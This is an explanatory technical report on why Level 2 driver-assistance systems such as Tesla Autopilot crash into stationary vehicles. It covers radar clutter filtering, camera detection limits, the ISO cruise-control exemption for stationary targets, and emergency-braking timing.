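# Why driver assistance hits stopped vehicles, crossing trucks and motorcyclists

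## What the car senses and what the driver is left to do

Level 2 driver assistance steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and remains responsible. Since the mid-2010s, cars using it have repeatedly hit trailers crossing the road, vehicles stopped in the lane, overturned trucks, and motorcycles ahead at night. Most of these are large, and a person looking through the windscreen would usually have seen them easily. The explanation for these crashes begins with which tasks the car does and which it leaves to the driver.

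### Who is driving

The number 2 comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature handles both, typically in free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, according to the association's newsletter, SAE Update (2022). From Level 3 upward, the system does the driving while it is on. *Driver Assistance Technologies*, a guide for car buyers from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts Levels 0, 1 and 2 under the same heading, "You Drive, You Monitor". NHTSA adds that consumers cannot buy anything higher, but Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*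 notes one exception, Mercedes' Level 3 Drive Pilot, which is authorized only for certain roads in California and Nevada.

The level depends on the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. The driver's role does not depend on how the driver behaves. For example, SAE International says that someone who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the task of driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, applies the same rule to people who have their feet off the pedals and are not steering.

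### Four functions that a crash can involve

Level 2 consists of two functions that run continuously. Lane centring uses a camera to find the lane and steers the car towards the middle of it. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a chosen speed and slows to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead.

Two other functions work in the background, whether or not the driver has switched on Level 2. Forward collision warning compares the car's speed with the speed and distance of the vehicle in front and sounds an alarm when a crash is near, but it does not brake. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when its software predicts an imminent collision. NHTSA distinguishes two forms of AEB. Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes too weakly, and crash imminent braking acts when the driver does not brake at all. SAE International leaves warnings and AEB outside its levels because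 a warning automates nothing and AEB acts only briefly. US law also treats them as separate functions. FMVSS 127, the federal standard that NHTSA amended in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), requires AEB, pedestrian AEB and forward collision warning on all new light vehicles.

Suppose a car at Level 2 runs into the back of a stopped van. The cruise control failed to slow the car, probably several seconds before the impact. The collision warning either did not sound or sounded to no effect. The emergency braking did nothing, or too little. Lane centring may have worked correctly and kept the car pointed at the van. An engineer would want to know which of these functions failed, so "the system failed" is too vague a description.

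Tesla describes its systems even more narrowly than the regulator does. *About Autopilot*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, warns that Autopilot "is not a collision warning or avoidance system". Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist* says that automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces the severity of an impact and "is not designed to avoid a collision", whereas NHTSA describes AEB as braking in time to avoid a crash or mitigate it. Tesla doesn't promise that any function in the car will prevent a crash, and leaves that job to the driver.

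### What each sensor measures

A camera records colour, texture and shape in fine detail, so software can tell a van from a road sign and find the lane markings. It does not measure distance or speed, which the software has to work out from the images. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this among the camera's main drawbacks, along with its dependence on light and weather, and *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates its operation at night as poor.

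Radar has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It sends out radio waves and measures distance by timing the echoes. The shift in an echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the speed at which an object is approaching or receding. *CLOCs-R* (2026) reports that automotive radar reaches 250 metres or more and that darkness and bad weather affect it less. But its picture is coarse, so a metal sign beside the lane can be hard to tell from a car in it, and *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* lists "many false positives" as a characteristic fault. Radar is also less sensitive to static objects, partly because engineers filter its echoes in a way that dates back to the first radar cruise controls.

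Lidar scans the surroundings with laser light and builds a three-dimensional map of points. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* reports that it measures distances accurately to the centimetre. Lidar also works without daylight, but it costs more, and fog, rain and snow degrade it. On K-Radar, a dataset that includes recordings made in bad weather, radar reached an average precision (a detection score with a maximum of 100) of 44.5 in heavy snow, compared with 29.7 for lidar.

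I would not lean hard on any single figure of this kind.

 

Published sources disagree about whether cameras or radar have the longer range. The survey of sensor failures gives cameras up to 250 metres and radar up to 200, while *All You Need for Object Detection* rates the camera's range as moderate and radar's as very long. Viktor (2026), in *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation*, reviewed 65 studies and found that no sensor was consistently superior. The results depended on hardware generation, dataset, weather, range and metric.

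Many carmakers try to remedy this by combining sensors, but whether one sensor can detect what another misses depends on how the software combines their data. In CenterFusion, a research design that *CLOCs-R* discusses, the software first finds objects in the camera image and then attaches radar echoes to them. This sharply reduced errors in estimated speed but hardly increased the number of objects found, because radar could only refine what the camera had already detected. If the camera missed a van, the software would not detect it even if the radar received a strong echo.

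Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *What will result from NHTSA's Tesla Autopilot investigation?* (2021) described the usual Level 2 equipment as a long-range radar with one or more cameras. Tesla's cars once carried both, but the article noted that the company had recently stopped using radar in North America. Tesla's driver assistance now runs on cameras.

### One standing van, from image to brakes

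A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h, or 67 mph) towards a van standing in its lane. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional driving software as a chain of detection, tracking and prediction, followed by planning and control.

The car first runs an object detector, a neural network trained to find objects in an image and label them from a fixed list of classes, such as car, truck or pedestrian. (Objects outside the list are a separate problem.) When it detects the van, it outputs a box around it and a label. The network learned to do this from examples, and the mix of situations in those examples is its training distribution. Vans seen squarely from behind in daylight are common in almost any training distribution, but a van standing at an angle in the dark, half hidden by flares, is uncommon, and the detector may produce no box for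 it.

That is a missed detection, meaning the system does not respond to a real hazard. The opposite error is a false alarm, meaning the system warns or brakes when there is no real hazard. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. If engineers make a detector report fainter evidence, it will miss fewer vans but also report more shadows and signs. Tesla drivers can make a small version of this choice by setting the collision warning to early, medium or late.

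Next, tracking links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the software treats them as one van and can estimate its motion. A common tool is the Kalman filter, which predicts where the object will be a moment later and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. The software can fail to link the boxes, or it can misjudge the van's speed and treat a stopped van as a slow one. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, NHTSA knows of incidents in which a Tesla system either never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it.

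Path prediction estimates where the van and the car will be over the next few seconds. Even if the van is stationary, the software must establish that it is in the car's path. On a bend, or with the van half on the shoulder, a small error in the estimated position can place the van outside the lane. Tesla says AEB may brake wrongly or not at all when a vehicle is "partially in the path of travel". With a truck crossing the road, the software could wrongly predict that the truck will clear the lane in time.

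The last step is the decision to brake, which is based on time to collision, the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. At 40 metres, the time to collision is 20 seconds for a car moving 2 metres per second slower, but 1.3 seconds for the standing van. Tesla says its collision warning monitors an area of up to 160 metres, which at this speed is 5.3 seconds from the van. Gentle braking, at 3 metres per second squared, would need 150 of those metres. So to stop smoothly, the software has to recognize the van almost at the edge of that area. If it waits for more evidence, it has to brake hard. Even with a correct box, track and prediction, the system can brake too late because its threshold is too cautious. The driver can also cancel AEB by steering sharply or accelerating hard.

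Errors in this chain mostly pass forward. Stratil and colleagues note that detection errors carry through tracking and prediction, and that useful context is lost at each boundary. Kapse (2026) writes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the surrounding scene. For the van, that scene might include warning cones, or other drivers already changing lanes.

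Some newer systems replace the chain with a single network that turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking. These end-to-end systems can use the whole scene, but Kapse finds that they depend heavily on large and varied training data. They can still miss the van, and because they leave no box or track for an investigator to inspect, it is harder to find out where the failure occurred.

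### The driver's half of the failure

A crash at Level 2 normally happens only when the system does not respond to the hazard and the supervising driver does not make up for it in time. A driver who looks up with 1.3 seconds left may be attentive and still crash.

Drivers stop supervising partly because of how the system is designed. A researcher wrote in The Conversation in 2022 that earlier versions of Tesla's system checked attention by asking drivers to move the steering wheel, which they can do without looking at the road. In 2021 Tesla announced that it had begun to use cameras inside the car. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the company says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene. Regulators respond that many drivers in accidents described a car that behaved erratically without warning. The driver's failure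 deserves its own study, and this report examines why the car did not respond in the first place.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Many of the crashes on record involve Tesla cars, and Tesla has sold two Level 2 products that are easy to confuse. Autopilot usually means adaptive cruise control, which Tesla calls Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, combined with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, attempts the whole trip. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes a system that follows a route on any type of road, turns at intersections and changes lanes, but still "requires active driver supervision". FSD remains at Level 2, as TechSpot noted in August 2026, whereas Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4. FSD is also distinct from Tesla's Cybercab, a car without pedals or a steering wheel, which the company put into commercial service in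 Austin in September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

Tesla has changed both its driver-assistance products and their names. In late 2025 its manual still used "Autopilot" for the whole suite, including FSD. By August 2026, Tesla's *About Self-Driving* called the suite "Self-Driving". Tesla stopped including Autopilot on new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America in January 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026). Edmunds' *Tesla Kills Autopilot in the United States* adds that new cars there keep cruise control, but automatic steering requires FSD at $99 a month. In Ireland, Tesla still listed Autopilot as standard in July. Older cars with the older software also remain on the road.

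The difference between Autopilot and FSD matters for crash research, but the public record often doesn't separate them. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, worked from redacted federal filings, which do not show which of the two systems was engaged. Failures of 2019 lane-keeping software and 2026 FSD can therefore end up under the same label.

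The crash patterns drew attention one at a time. Crashes into trailers crossing the road were the first, in 2016. Crashes into vehicles stopped in the lane drew wide attention from 2018. Many of those vehicles were fire engines and police cars at the scene of an earlier accident. Engineers had known since the radar cruise controls of the 1990s that the systems handled stationary objects poorly. Crashes into overturned trucks and other objects lying in the road drew attention around 2020, and crashes into motorcyclists from behind at night did so in 2022.

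## How radar cruise control came to ignore stationary objects (1990s to 2015)

Adaptive cruise control reached the market in the 1990s. The first Japanese systems measured the gap to the car ahead with a laser, and in 1999 Mercedes-Benz put a radar version, Distronic, into its S-Class. US heavy trucks already had collision-warning radars. *Radar Based Adaptive Cruise Control for Truck Applications* describes using these radars for cruise control as well, after they had been on trucks for about two years.

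Engineers designed these systems to follow another vehicle along a motorway. Most of the systems slowed down for moving vehicles and left everything stationary to the driver, because a small radar is limited in what it can measure.

### Range, speed and angle

A typical automotive radar transmits at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. The common type sends short sweeps of rising frequency, called chirps. An echo from 100 metres away takes 0.67 microseconds to return, and by then the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency. *Assessing the Robustness of LiDAR, Radar and Depth Cameras Against Ill-Reflecting Surfaces* (2023) explains that the radar mixes the outgoing and returning signals, and that the difference between their frequencies, called the beat frequency, grows with the distance to the object. Radar measures distance very well. Most current millimetre-wave radars can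 separate objects whose distances differ by only 4 to 10 centimetres, according to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025).

The radar measures speed by comparing one chirp with the next. In 20 microseconds, the car from the previous section, travelling at 30 metres per second, gets 0.6 millimetres closer to a standing van. The radio wave's round trip shortens by 1.2 millimetres, nearly a third of a wavelength, and the radar measures that as a change in the echo's phase. The rate of this phase change, in cycles per second, is the Doppler shift, 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. For the van it is 2 × 30 / 0.0039, or about 15.4 kHz.

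The Doppler shift reflects only motion along the line between the radar and the object, so a trailer crossing the road at right angles adds almost nothing to it, however fast the trailer is going. *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* (2026) lists this limit among the main problems of even the newest sensors.

Small radars are poor at measuring angle. An echo from one side reaches the nearest antenna in a row slightly before it reaches the others, and the software works out the direction from those differences. A wider row can separate objects that are closer together in angle. For N antennas half a wavelength apart, *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* gives a formula for the smallest angle the radar can separate, which simplifies to about 2/N radians straight ahead. Eight antennas can separate objects 14 degrees apart, but separating objects 4 degrees apart takes about 29 antennas,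 in a row nearly 6 centimetres wide. Some early sensors instead used a motor to swing a single narrow beam from side to side, but the width of that beam also depends on the size of the antenna.

### Everything that stands still approaches at the same speed

Seen from a moving car, all stationary objects have the same velocity, which *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (2022) states as the negative of the car's own. At 30 metres per second, the arithmetic looks like this:

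| Object ahead | Closing speed along the line of sight | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| Car travelling at 28 m/s | 2 m/s | 1.0 kHz |
| Truck travelling at 22 m/s | 8 m/s | 4.1 kHz |
| Truck stopped in the lane | 30 m/s | 15.4 kHz |
| Bridge over the road, 100 m away | 30 m/s | 15.4 kHz |
| Sign 5° to the side | 29.9 m/s | 15.3 kHz |

The two moving vehicles stand out clearly by their Doppler shifts. The shifts of the stopped truck and the bridge differ by about a tenth of a percent, because the bridge is slightly above the line of travel. Engineers call echoes from objects that pose no hazard, such as signs, bridges and guardrails, "clutter", and the stopped truck's Doppler shift falls within the same range as theirs.

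A radar can tell two objects apart only if they differ in range, speed or angle. When a moving car passes a sign, the difference in speed separates them even if they are at the same distance and in nearly the same direction. If a truck is stopped next to the sign, only the angle can separate them, and that is still hard for a small sensor. *Spatial Angular Pseudo-Derivative Search Algorithm* (2026) tested a commercial radar chip on two metal reflectors at the same range and speed, placed 7 degrees apart (equivalent to about 12 metres at a range of 100 metres). Of the methods that need little computation, only the paper's new one both counted the reflectors correctly and located them precisely.

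### Two lanes wide and no height

A radar beam 4 degrees wide is about 7 metres across at a distance of 100 metres (2 × 100 × tan 2°), or roughly two lanes, and more than 10 metres across at 150 metres. A van in the lane and a van on the shoulder can therefore both be inside it. Software can locate a single strong echo more precisely than the beam width, but a truck beside a guardrail returns more than one echo.

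Even a perfect angle measurement would not show whether the object is in the car's path, since the road may bend. Early systems predicted the path from the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is turning. Suppose the car is about to enter a curve with a radius of 500 metres. Its yaw rate is still zero, so the software predicts a straight path, but 100 metres ahead the lane is 10 metres to one side of it. A sign on the outside of the bend then appears to be directly in the car's path.

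Radar was even worse at measuring height. Because cars move in a plane, designers used their few antennas to measure horizontal angle. *Automotive Elevation Mapping with Interferometric Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2025) points out that without a vertical angle, the radar cannot tell whether the car can pass under or over an object. With a single horizontal row of antennas, objects at the same range and bearing end up in the same cell of the radar image, regardless of their height.

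Consider a radar with a vertical beam of 4 degrees, mounted half a metre above a level road, and a bridge with 5 metres of clearance. The bridge is inside the beam at every distance beyond about 129 metres, and a manhole cover stays inside it until the car is about 14 metres away. At 150 metres, the bridge, the cover and a standing van can therefore all return an echo with the same range, bearing and speed. A car travelling at 30 metres per second has to start braking at about that distance to slow gently. The bridge drops out of the beam as the car gets closer, but a cruise control that waited to see whether the echo disappeared would brake late for the van.

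Researchers later found a way to estimate height without a vertical row of antennas. Part of the radio wave bounces off the road on its way to the object or back, and interferes with the part that travels directly. As the car approaches, this makes the echo alternately strengthen and weaken, faster for higher objects. *FMCW Radar Height Estimation of Moving Vehicles by Analyzing Multipath Reflections* (2023) tested the method with a metal reflector at heights of up to 2.5 metres and found it suitable for cars. An earlier group had used the same effect to tell bridges from stationary vehicles, which is done at distances of 50 to 200 metres according to *Height estimation for automotive MIMO radar with group-sparse reconstruction* (2019). The pattern only appears over a stretch of driving, so the car uses up braking distance while the software collects data.

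Overhead structures kept causing problems well after 2015. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, cite a comma.ai driving campaign that looked for cases where automatic emergency braking had acted wrongly and the driver had not braked. Overhead structures triggered two of the ten cases it found. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they confirm that the problem outlasted the first generation of sensors.

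### Follow what has moved

Engineers designed cruise control to respond to moving vehicles because Doppler could pick them out, while nothing could reliably pick out stopped ones. The software first works out an object's speed by subtracting the speed at which the car is closing on it from the car's own speed. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a closing speed of 8 means the object ahead is travelling at 22, and a closing speed of 30 means it is stationary.

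The car's speed can come from its wheel sensors or from the radar itself. *MIMO-SAR* (2021) describes the radar method. Echoes from stationary objects all fit one curve, on which the measured speed decreases as the angle from the direction of travel increases. Two stationary objects are enough to calculate how the sensor is moving. An algorithm fits the curve to random samples of echoes, keeps the large group that fits it, and sets aside the rest as moving objects or stray reflections.

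Next, the software tracks each object over time and records whether it has ever moved. The cruise control then picks the nearest object in the car's predicted path that has moved since tracking began. It therefore slows down behind a car that brakes to a halt, because the radar tracked that car while it was moving, but it doesn't slow down for a car that was already stationary when it came into range.

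NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test* (2005) documents this rule in unusual detail. General Motors and its partners fitted Buick LeSabres with a 76.5 GHz scanning radar and lent them to 96 ordinary drivers in Michigan, who covered 137,000 miles. The cruise control followed only objects that were moving or had moved. The cars also had a forward collision warning that used the same radar but did react to stationary objects, so the test incidentally shows what the cruise control would have had to handle if it had reacted to them too.

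The warnings annoyed drivers from the start, and about half the warnings were for stationary objects beside the road. Drivers were so much less satisfied than in the pilot tests that the team rewrote the software during the trial. The first 15 drivers used the original version. The next 15 used a version that dropped every warning about an object never seen moving. The remaining 66 used a third version, which restored those warnings with additional checks.

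The cars were well equipped for their time. They had a function for rejecting bridges, and they estimated the shape of the road from the yaw rate, a digital map with GPS, a camera that followed the lane markings, and the paths of other vehicles. Even so, only a third of the most urgent warnings concerned a vehicle that stayed in the driver's lane. Most of the others came from signs and mailboxes, vehicles that were turning off, or the driver's own lane changes. When asked to disregard price, 75 percent of drivers were interested in buying the cruise control and 45 percent in buying the warning system. NHTSA's report attributes part of that difference to warnings that drivers did not believe.

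This was a single supplier group's prototype, and later radars were better. But those numbers make it hard to call the designers of early ACC careless. Braking for a mailbox on a motorway can cause a crash, whereas a warning about one is only a nuisance.

### The radar receives the echo

Carmakers filter out radar reflections from stationary objects, which is much closer to the truth about why cars hit stopped vehicles than the popular explanation that radar cannot detect them. After a Tesla hit a parked fire engine in January 2018, Firstpost's *How could a semi-autonomous Tesla Model S not see a massive, red fire truck* said that the truck was invisible to the radar, but also mentioned the filtering. The two claims conflict, because software can only filter out reflections that the radar has received.

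The Buick test is fairly strong evidence that car radar detects stationary objects. Its radar picked up roadside signs and mailboxes, and the warning function sounded an alarm for them, while the cruise control in the same car took no action. The method in *MIMO-SAR* also depends on echoes from stationary objects. Physics contradicts the popular claim that radar cannot detect a stopped truck, because the truck has a large Doppler shift when seen from a moving car. A vehicle travelling ahead at the same speed as the car has a shift near zero.

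The claim is closer to true for a stationary radar, because a stopped vehicle has no Doppler shift relative to it. *A Systematic Evaluation of Infrastructure-Based Radar System for Highway Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested a roadside radar that detected only 56.8 percent of the vehicles present, and gives as one reason that Doppler-based processing is less sensitive to slow traffic. A car's software creates much the same situation when it subtracts the car's own speed, because a stopped truck then has a speed of zero, like the guardrail beside it.

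Radar can miss some stationary objects because they return a weak echo. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that an echo's strength varies with the object's material, its shape and the angle at which the wave strikes. For the rear of a large truck, however, the radar more likely measured the distance and closing speed correctly, and the software classified the truck as background. Engineers can change that software without replacing the radar, provided that something else in the car can supply evidence that the object is an obstacle.

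### What the standard and the manuals said

Since its first edition, the international standard for adaptive cruise control, ISO 15622, has explicitly allowed systems not to respond to stationary targets (ISO, 2002). If the maker designs a system that way, the owner's manual must say so.

The rest of the standard fits that exemption, because it specifies a device for following other vehicles. The system must be able to measure the gap to the vehicle ahead out to a distance equal to the highest speed the driver can set multiplied by the longest following time at that speed. For a top setting of 30 metres per second and a following time of 2.2 seconds, this distance is 66 metres. ISO (2010), which kept the exemption, limited average automatic braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, and at that rate a car needs 129 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. A cruise control could therefore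 meet the standard with a sensor whose range was about half of what it would need to stop for a stationary van.

ISO (2018) extended the exemption to slow objects, defined as those moving at less than 1 metre per second or less than 10 percent of the car's own speed, whichever is higher. For a car doing 108 km/h, that covers anything slower than about 11 km/h. Under the 2018 edition, systems that work down to a standstill should still try to stop behind a vehicle they are already tracking, which makes the old rule about movement official. A draft of the fourth edition, which ISO has sent to its members for a twelve-week ballot, still requires no reaction to stationary or slow objects. Carmakers may do more than the standard requires.

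Carmakers described these limits in their manuals. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, from an S60 manual that appears to date from late 2013, judging by its version code, says that adaptive cruise control does not brake for people, animals, bicycles or motorcycles, and adds: "Nor for oncoming, slow or stationary vehicles and objects." It also warns that the radar's ability to detect vehicles drops significantly when their speed differs greatly from the car's own. The system therefore performs worst at high closing speeds, which are the most dangerous.

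The Dodge Charger's manual, in an undated chapter called *Understanding the Features of Your Vehicle*, states that ACC "will not react" when the car you are following leaves the lane and reveals a stationary car ahead, a situation known as a cut-out. The manual presents this lack of response as ordinary behaviour of the product.

### What a camera adds

The Buicks of 2003 used their forward camera only to find lane markings. A camera with an object detector can also show that the object at the position of a stationary echo looks like the back of a van, which gives the software a second reason not to ignore the echo. The software can then brake for anything that has moved or that the camera identifies as a vehicle in the lane. This allows it to brake for a van that has been standing still the whole time, while still ignoring bridges and manhole covers.

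The drawback is that the camera must now recognize a stopped van before the system will respond to it. As an invented example, suppose a radar reports 100 stationary objects in the path during a long drive, all of them clutter, and the camera mistakes one of them for a vehicle. False alarms fall from 100 to one. But if the same camera fails to recognize one stopped vehicle in ten, the combined system will miss at least one in ten, however strong the radar echo. Any system that requires both sensors to agree will ignore a stopped vehicle that the camera fails to recognize, just as it ignores a bridge.

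Many cars had both sensors for years without using them together in this way. *Why emergency braking systems sometimes hit parked cars and lane dividers*, a 2018 Ars Technica article, reported that the cruise control and the lane-keeping system often came from different suppliers and did not necessarily share data. The camera might have had some information about a stopped car, but the radar controlled the braking. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst and former automotive engineer, told Ars Technica that emergency braking would generally respond to a stationary object at 30 mph but would ignore a stationary car at closing speeds above about 50 mph. Systems that now braked for stationary cars in town therefore still ignored them on the motorway, where drivers were most likely to be using cruise control.

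### Radar that measures height

The other remedy is imaging radar, also called 4D radar, which measures elevation as well as range, horizontal angle and speed along the line of sight. It uses several transmitters and several receivers, and each transmitter-receiver pair acts like one antenna in a much larger array. Twelve transmitters and sixteen receivers give 192 of these virtual antennas, far more than a designer could fit behind a car's grille as separate parts.

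*3D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Novel View Synthesis* (2026) describes a radar whose virtual row is 86 elements long and about 16 centimetres wide, with a horizontal resolution of 1.4 degrees. At 100 metres that is 2.4 metres, less than the width of a lane, so the radar can separate a van in the lane from one in the next lane, which the 4-degree beam could not. But because all 86 elements lie in one row, the data contain no height, and the finer horizontal resolution does not help distinguish a bridge over the road from a stopped vehicle on it.

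To measure height, a radar needs antennas stacked vertically, and at motorway distances it needs many of them. From 150 metres away, the underside of the bridge in the earlier example is only about 1 degree above the roof of a van 2.5 metres tall. By the 2/N formula, separating the two would take a column of about 115 antennas, 22 centimetres high. The car's own movements also cause errors. If the nose dips by 1 degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimated height of an object 150 metres away is off by 2.6 metres, which is enough to make a bridge appear to be on the road or a van appear to be above the road.

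The sensors that researchers use today fall short of that. In K-Radar, the bad-weather dataset, the radar divides 30 degrees of elevation into 37 steps of about 0.8 degrees. But *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) calls the vertical resolution coarse, because the radar can't necessarily separate two objects that are one step apart. The paper's software keeps only the strongest echo across all heights and discards the rest of the vertical information, which the paper describes as standard practice for 4D radar. This makes sense for a program meant to recognize scenes in snow, since most traffic lies within a narrow band of heights, but it also removes the one measurement that would distinguish a stopped truck from an overhead sign.

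Sparse data, ghost objects from indirect reflections, and imprecise positions for small or distant objects also remain problems, according to *4D-CAAL* (2026). *Stereo 4D Radar for 3D Object Detection* describes mounting two radars side by side to address the Doppler problem. Each radar measures motion along its own line of sight, and the software can use the two values to calculate an object's actual speed and direction, which a single radar cannot do for a vehicle crossing the road. According to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, signal processing for conventional automotive radar is mature, while learned methods of suppressing clutter in imaging radar are still developing rapidly.

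## Why emergency braking waits until the last moment (2003 to 2016)

Cruise control can leave a stopped van to the driver, who is supposed to be watching, but automatic emergency braking (AEB) is meant for moments when the driver isn't. AEB still has to distinguish the van from the same bridges, signs and manhole covers, and if it picks the wrong object, it brakes hard for no reason. Engineers dealt with this mainly by making AEB wait until the last moment to brake.

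### From the first systems to the 2016 pledge

Honda sold one of the first emergency braking systems in Japan in 2003, on its Inspire saloon. The software warned the driver, then braked hard once a crash was almost certain, to reduce the speed of the impact. In 2008 Volvo introduced City Safety, which could stop the car completely but worked only up to about 30 km/h.

In the United States, carmakers agreed to adopt AEB before any rule required it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the government announced that 20 carmakers with more than 99 percent of the US market would make AEB standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022 (IIHS, 2016). NHTSA gave them until September 2025 for the heaviest pickups and vans. According to SlashGear's *20 Automakers Commit To Auto-Braking Cars By 2022*, the agency estimated that a voluntary deal would work at least three years sooner than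 a regulation and would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in the meantime.

The pledge required little. As ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB* (2026) describes it, the system had to take at least 10 mph off the car's speed in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or 5 mph in both. A car that hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test therefore passed. IIHS confirmed on 2 December 2026 that all 20 companies had kept the promise, with Stellantis the last to do so. Most current systems do much better than the pledge required, but for years a buyer could not tell from the words "automatic emergency braking" on a window sticker what the car would do on a motorway.

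### When the odds justify braking

Let p be the probability that the car will hit something unless it brakes. If the car brakes, it risks a false alarm, with probability 1 − p and cost F. If it does not brake, it risks a missed detection, with probability p and cost M. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds that the hazard is real. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the odds are better than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 percent. Production software does not have to contain this formula, but any threshold an engineer chooses implies some ratio of F to M.

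The same rule explains why cars warn before they brake: a needless beep costs less than needless braking, so weaker odds justify it.

The harm from a false alarm, F, is hard to measure. It includes the jolt, the risk that the car behind fails to stop, and what the driver does afterwards. An owner who switches AEB off after three false brakings won't have it in any real emergency that follows. Engineers who worry about trust are in effect adding that future loss to F.

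### Five million harmless echoes

Because real emergencies are rare, a rule that tolerates odds of 1 to 100 is less generous than it sounds. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose a radar picks up 10 harmless stationary echoes per mile, and a driver meets one true emergency in 500,000 miles. The software then has to classify 5 million harmless echoes for each emergency. Even if it recognizes every emergency and mistakes only one harmless echo in 100,000 for a hazard, it will brake wrongly 50 times for each time it brakes correctly. That is one false braking every 10,000 miles, or about one a year for many drivers.

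This software correctly dismisses 99.999 percent of harmless echoes, but 50 of every 51 times it brakes, it does so needlessly. Under the decision rule, that is acceptable only if a miss does more than 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. The error rate would have to fall to one in 5 million harmless echoes to produce only one false braking for every true one.

Real crash rates suggest that the invented emergency is, if anything, too common. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is a data-sharing venture of carmakers and NHTSA. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) counted 5,213 police-reported crashes in which a vehicle without AEB ran into the one ahead, over 23.7 billion miles, or about one per 4.5 million miles. Many emergencies presumably end in a near miss, so the two figures needn't match.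 But if only those crashes counted as true emergencies, the same software would brake falsely about 450 times for each true emergency.

Carnegie Mellon engineer Phil Koopman said in Carrier Management (2019), an insurance trade journal, that a car that braked for every object it sensed would produce endless false alarms, though he gave no figures.

Waiting is an easy way to improve the odds of a correct braking decision, because each further radar sweep and camera image adds evidence. As the car gets closer, the bridge leaves the radar beam, the sign moves off to the side, and a driver who was going to brake or steer has usually done so. How long the software can wait depends on the speed.

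### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

A car closing on a stopped van at speed v, with full braking at a deceleration a, needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives the time to collision at which braking must begin:

t(brake) = v / (2a)

The driver's other way out is to steer. To miss the van, the car has to move sideways by some distance y. With a constant sideways acceleration a_lat, it moves ½ × a_lat × t² in time t, so the swerve must begin at:

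t(steer) = √(2y / a_lat)

Only the first formula includes speed. A car going twice as fast must start braking twice as early and at four times the distance, but the last moment to swerve is still the same number of seconds before impact.

Suppose full braking on a dry road gives a = 9 m/s², a violent swerve gives a_lat = 5 m/s², and y is 2 metres, roughly the width of a car. The last moment to steer is then 0.89 seconds before impact at any speed. At 16.1 metres per second, or 58 km/h (36 mph), the last moment to brake is also 0.89 seconds before impact. Above that speed, braking has to start while the driver could still steer clear.

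| Speed towards a stopped van | Braking must start | Steering must start | Impact speed if the car brakes only once steering is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.46 s, 3.9 m away | 0.89 s, 7.5 m away | none, the car stops |
| 50 km/h | 0.77 s, 10.7 m away | 0.89 s, 12.4 m away | none, the car stops |
| 80 km/h | 1.23 s, 27 m away | 0.89 s, 20 m away | 42 km/h |
| 108 km/h | 1.67 s, 50 m away | 0.89 s, 27 m away | 74 km/h |
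| 130 km/h | 2.01 s, 72 m away | 0.89 s, 32 m away | 97 km/h |

At 30 km/h, the software can wait until it is too late for the driver to avoid the van and still prevent the crash. If the van is really there, the braking can't be called premature. Volvo's City Safety works in this speed range, and both of the pledge's test speeds (19 and 40 km/h) are also below the crossover. At 108 km/h, a system that waits until steering is impossible can only reduce the impact speed to 74 km/h. That still removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy, which may save a life.

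The crossover speed falls to about 47 km/h on a wet road, where braking and swerving might both be a third weaker. It falls to 41 km/h if the van stands halfway into the lane and the driver needs to move only 1 metre sideways. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so real systems must act a little earlier than the table shows.

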